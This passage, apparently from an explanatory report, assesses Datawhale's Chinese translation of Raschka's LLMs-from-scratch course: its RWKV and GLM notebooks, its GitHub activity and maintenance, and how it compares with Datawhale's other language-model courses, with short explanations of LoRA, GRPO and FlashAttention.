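According to the RWKV project, the state in versions 5 and 6 holds 66 times the model's width in numbers per layer. For a model with Llama 3 8B's width and depth, the state takes 16.5 MiB at 2 bytes per number, the same as Llama's KV cache for 132 tokens. Unlike the cache, the state doesn't grow with the text. The time per new token also stays constant, whereas attention must read a longer cache for each new token.

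But Llama's cache keeps every token's key and value separately, so a query can still retrieve a telephone number from thousands of tokens back. RWKV has to fit everything into the same 16.5 MiB, and no fixed-size state can hold an arbitrarily long text exactly. The RWKV wiki compares this part of the model to "longer-term, lower accuracy memory".

Peng and colleagues trained version 4 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found little sign of the loss on ordinary benchmarks, where the models did about as well as transformers of similar size and training compute. They acknowledge that RWKV may do worse when a task depends on small details from much earlier. They also found the model unusually sensitive to the order of a prompt. On one task, reordering the prompt raised the score from 44.2% to 74.8%. This is probably because, when the question comes last, the model has already compressed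 the passage by the time it reads the question. A transformer can go back to the passage's keys and values after reading the question.

### What the original repository has gained since

Datawhale's volunteers took the course well beyond the book with these notebooks, and Raschka has since done the same. He announced that the original repository now has versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Olmo in sizes that run locally and work with the book's training scripts. The repository also covers grouped-query attention and KV caching, so English readers no longer need Datawhale's Llama 3 notebook.

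Raschka's newer material also covers multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values before storing them, and sliding-window attention, which uses only the most recent tokens. It includes mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward networks, and Gated DeltaNet. Of these, Gated DeltaNet is the most similar to RWKV, because both have a fixed-size matrix as their state and decay that depends on the input.

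Only GLM and RWKV remain distinctive in Datawhale's version, since neither is among the highlights Raschka lists. The RWKV series is the more valuable of the two because its five successive versions let a learner see what each change was meant to fix, while GLM-4 differs from Llama 3 in a handful of settings.

Both series stop in 2024, as far as the project's description and SourcePulse's summary show. RWKV-7, whose paper came out in March 2025, changes how the model writes to its state. Before storing a new value for a key, it partly removes what the state already returns for that key, which reduces interference between stored values. The first feature of RWKV-8 followed in May 2025.

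GLM has changed even more. Raschka's *Large Language Models* page lists notes from August 2026 on GLM-5.3-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model. It combines multi-head latent attention and DeepSeek's sparse attention with KDA, a recurrent layer broadly similar to Gated DeltaNet. Raschka's newer notebooks and Datawhale's RWKV series are better preparation for understanding that model than the GLM-4 notebook.

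## How widely is it used, and where does it stand among Datawhale's courses?

The Datawhale version had 4,439 stars and 611 forks on GitHub by 1 November 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms. That is a respectable following for a free course in Chinese, but much smaller than those of the repository it translates and Datawhale's most popular courses.

### What the stars and forks show

The 4,439 stars show that many people came across the project and thought it worth marking, but not how many read the attention chapter or got its code to run. A user can star the project with one click without opening a notebook, and the star stays even if they never come back. Anyone can also download the notebooks without an account, and neither number includes those readers.

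A fork suggests a little more intent, because people usually fork a repository to change it or to keep a copy. But few forks seem to have led to a contribution, since only 28 people have ever opened a pull request (a proposal to merge a change), fewer than one for every 20 forks. Only 37 accounts watch the repository (get GitHub notifications about its activity).

Stars don't measure completeness either. MLNLP-World's translation covers more of the book but had only 1,354 stars when SourcePulse summarised it, about six months after the translation began. A repository's star count depends partly on its age and how well known its publisher is.

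New readers are still finding the Datawhale version, but it isn't clear how fast. Ecosyste.ms logged 158 new stars and 12 new forks in the past year, though the real numbers are probably higher because its log has only 293 of the 611 forks. SourcePulse gives an earlier count of 3,537 stars, but the count has no date, so it can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

### Who maintains it

Twenty-six people made the repository's 112 commits. The most active, under the name kewei, made 33, the next most active made 8, and eight people made one each. This is roughly what one would expect if volunteers each translated a piece, and the project credits contributors by chapter, according to SourcePulse. Datawhale was also open to outside work, merging 67 of 81 pull requests. Pull requests took four days to close on average.

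That active period seems to be over. In the year to November 2026, one person made all three commits, and the last push (upload of changes) was on 17 September 2026. Two people each opened a pull request, and Datawhale merged neither. An older SourcePulse summary listed the last commit as a year old when the repository was less than two years old, so most of the work probably dates from the first year.

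Readers who report problems have had little response. Fourteen people have opened 15 issues, which have about seven comments between them. The average time to close an issue is two minutes. With so few issues, a single one that took a day to close would have pushed the average above an hour and a half, so no maintainer can have spent a day on a problem and then closed the issue. More likely, someone opened an issue by mistake and closed it at once, and the others are still open. (Ecosyste.ms lists 16 open issues, one more than the total, because GitHub's counter includes open pull requests.)

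This matters more for some notebooks than for others. The explanation of attention won't go out of date, and the printed book is fixed. The code is more fragile because the project mostly lists minimum library versions, such as transformers 4.33.2 and openai 1.30.3, so a learner who installs the course today may get much newer versions than the volunteers tested. Notebooks that depend on transformers or openai are more likely to fail than the GPT chapters, which should be fairly safe because PyTorch's basic operations have changed little.

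Long periods without commits are not unusual for a finished course. Good First Issue's *datawhalechina repositories*, a list from about June 2026, gives 6 May as the date of the last commit to happy-llm, one of Datawhale's most popular courses. But work on llms-from-scratch-cn slowed while chapters were still marked "upcoming", and at three commits a year they may never appear.

### The original repository and Datawhale's largest projects

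The July counts below come from Datawhale's GitHub page.

| Repository | Started | Stars in July 2026 | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original repository | July 2023 | | 108,100 (9 November) |
| hello-agents | September 2025 | 65,500 | 86,500 (9 November) |
| happy-llm | By mid-2025 | 32,000 | 35,200 (undated) |
| self-llm | November 2023 | 31,200 | 32,500 (19 October) |
| llms-from-scratch-cn | February 2024 | | 4,439 (1 November) |

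Raschka's repository passed 100,000 stars in 2026. In November, it had 24 times as many stars as the Datawhale version, based on its count from Star History, a site that charts GitHub stars. It also had 16,700 forks, 27 times as many as the Datawhale version. It was gaining 420 stars a week, and at that rate it would gain as many stars as the Datawhale version has in total in less than eleven weeks.

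Datawhale's biggest success is hello-agents, a course on building agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools and acting on the results. The repository dates from 7 September 2025. Five months later it had 19,751 stars, according to Ecosyste.ms' *hello-agents*, and by November 2026 it had more than four times as many, according to Star History's *datawhalechina/hello-agents*.

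The self-llm course also starts from finished models, and teaches readers to run and fine-tune existing open models on Linux. Its count in the table comes from Star History's *datawhalechina/self-llm*. A preference for using models over building them can't explain the gap alone, because happy-llm has the learner build a model and still has about eight times as many stars as llms-from-scratch-cn, going by the count in HelloGitHub's *LLM Principles and Practice Tutorial from Scratch*.

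### Translations and original courses

A better explanation may be that happy-llm is a complete textbook that Datawhale wrote for its own readers. In the preface to *Happy-LLM*, Datawhale describes self-llm and llm-universe, both from late 2023, as original tutorials. It then says learners reported that there was still no complete course that explained language models from zero and guided them through building and training one.

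The preface mentions DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, so llms-from-scratch-cn had been public for at least most of a year when it was written. The team doesn't mention llms-from-scratch-cn, though someone on the team must have known of it, because the GitHub account logan-zou, which the book links among its core contributors, had opened two pull requests on it. The simplest explanation is that Datawhale didn't think an unfinished translation filled the gap.

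Some Datawhale courses combine translated and original material. Like llm-cookbook, llms-from-scratch-cn is mainly a translation, but its volunteers added the GLM, Llama 3 and RWKV notebooks. The diy-llm course adapts assignments from Stanford University and adds Chinese explanations and examples from Chinese models.

Datawhale's one-line description of its robotics course, every-embodied, has almost the same Chinese wording as the one for llms-from-scratch-cn, with a robot in place of the language model. It lists OpenVLA, SmolVLA and Pi0, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, instead of GLM4, Llama3 and RWKV6. Every-embodied had 2,620 stars in July 2026. The same volunteers may have written both descriptions, or one team may have borrowed from the other.

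### What each course has the learner build

In three other Datawhale courses, learners build language models or the systems around them. The courses differ mainly in how much prior knowledge they require and how far past pretraining they go.

| Course | Started | What the learner makes | Prerequisites | Fine-tuning and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llms-from-scratch-cn | February 2024 | A GPT model, then GLM, Llama 3 and RWKV | Basic Python; PyTorch helps | Fine-tuning "upcoming" |
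| tiny-universe | About 2024 | Small models, plus retrieval, agent and evaluation tools | Some deep learning | None listed |
| happy-llm | By mid-2025 | A LLaMA2-style model | Python; deep learning helps | Supervised fine-tuning |
| diy-llm | Probably late 2025 or 2026 | Six assignments, from a minimal model to evaluation | Good Python, PyTorch, deep learning, mathematics | Both |

Tiny-universe is the closest to llms-from-scratch-cn in popularity, with 4,800 stars and 14 contributors listed in beam's *datawhalechina/tiny-universe*, a profile from about May 2026. Datawhale calls it a "white-box" guide built entirely by hand. According to SourcePulse's *tiny-universe*, the learner writes a transformer, trains a small language model and builds an image generator without high-level toolkits.

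The course then covers the software around a model. The retrieval module finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can answer from documents that weren't in its training data. The agent module lets a model call tools, and the evaluation module scores the model's answers. Some of the training modules need only 2 GB of graphics memory. The course suits someone who wants to see a small version of a whole application, whereas the Datawhale version covers the model itself in more depth.

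The happy-llm course has seven chapters, four on theory and three on practice. It introduces attention with a Python dictionary in which "apple" has the value 10, "banana" 5 and "chair" 2. A search for "fruit" matches none of the keys exactly, so the course gives them weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The result is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 + 0 × 2 = 8. The course then replaces the hand-picked weights with dot products and softmax, which leads to the same formula as in Raschka's chapter 3. It also explains how software divides Chinese text into words, a problem that hardly arises in English because spaces separate the words.

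In chapter 5, the learner builds the model in PyTorch, trains a tokenizer, pretrains the model and fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. Datawhale offers two trained versions with 215 million parameters for download, one from before this fine-tuning and one from after, so a learner without a suitable GPU can compare them.

Chapter 6 covers larger training runs and LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the correction can be the product of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix, which together have 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. Datawhale marks the chapter as unfinished, and SourcePulse's *happy-llm* also lists it as in progress.

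The most demanding of these courses is diy-llm, which follows Percy Liang and Tatsu Hashimoto's Stanford course CS336. SourcePulse's *diy-llm* lists the six assignments: a minimal language model, faster GPU code, training across several GPUs, data processing, alignment and evaluation. Full training needs substantial GPU time, which SourcePulse suggests renting. At four months old, the course had 463 stars and some pages were still incomplete.

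Of the four courses, only diy-llm clearly has the learner practise alignment, further training that makes a model's answers better match what people want. One of the methods in that assignment is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores each one. The training program then subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation:

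advantage = (score − average) / standard deviation

If one of four answers is right and the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

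### Study groups and teaching

Datawhale organises study groups whose members work through a course task by task and often publish their notes. One member wrote up the second task of tiny-universe in *从零预训练一个tiny-llama#Datawhale组队学习Task2*. The member trained a tokenizer with 4,096 tokens, then left a small Llama-style model to train, expecting it to take about a day. The model continued a prompt about a girl called Lily meeting a Shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, with phrases like "She was so a friends with dark". The member noted that the loss was still high and suspected that the learning rate, the size of each training step, had been too large at the start.

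The notes also contain a mistake that the star count doesn't reflect. They wrongly describe FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, as an approximation that keeps only the most important weights. It gives the same result as ordinary attention, apart from rounding. It saves time by working through the scores in blocks, so the GPU never writes the full table of scores to its slower memory. The author might have noticed the mistake by writing the code, as learners do in diy-llm's second assignment.

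Nobody seems to have published similar study-group notes on llms-from-scratch-cn or an account of a class that used it, though groups may have worked through it without publishing anything.
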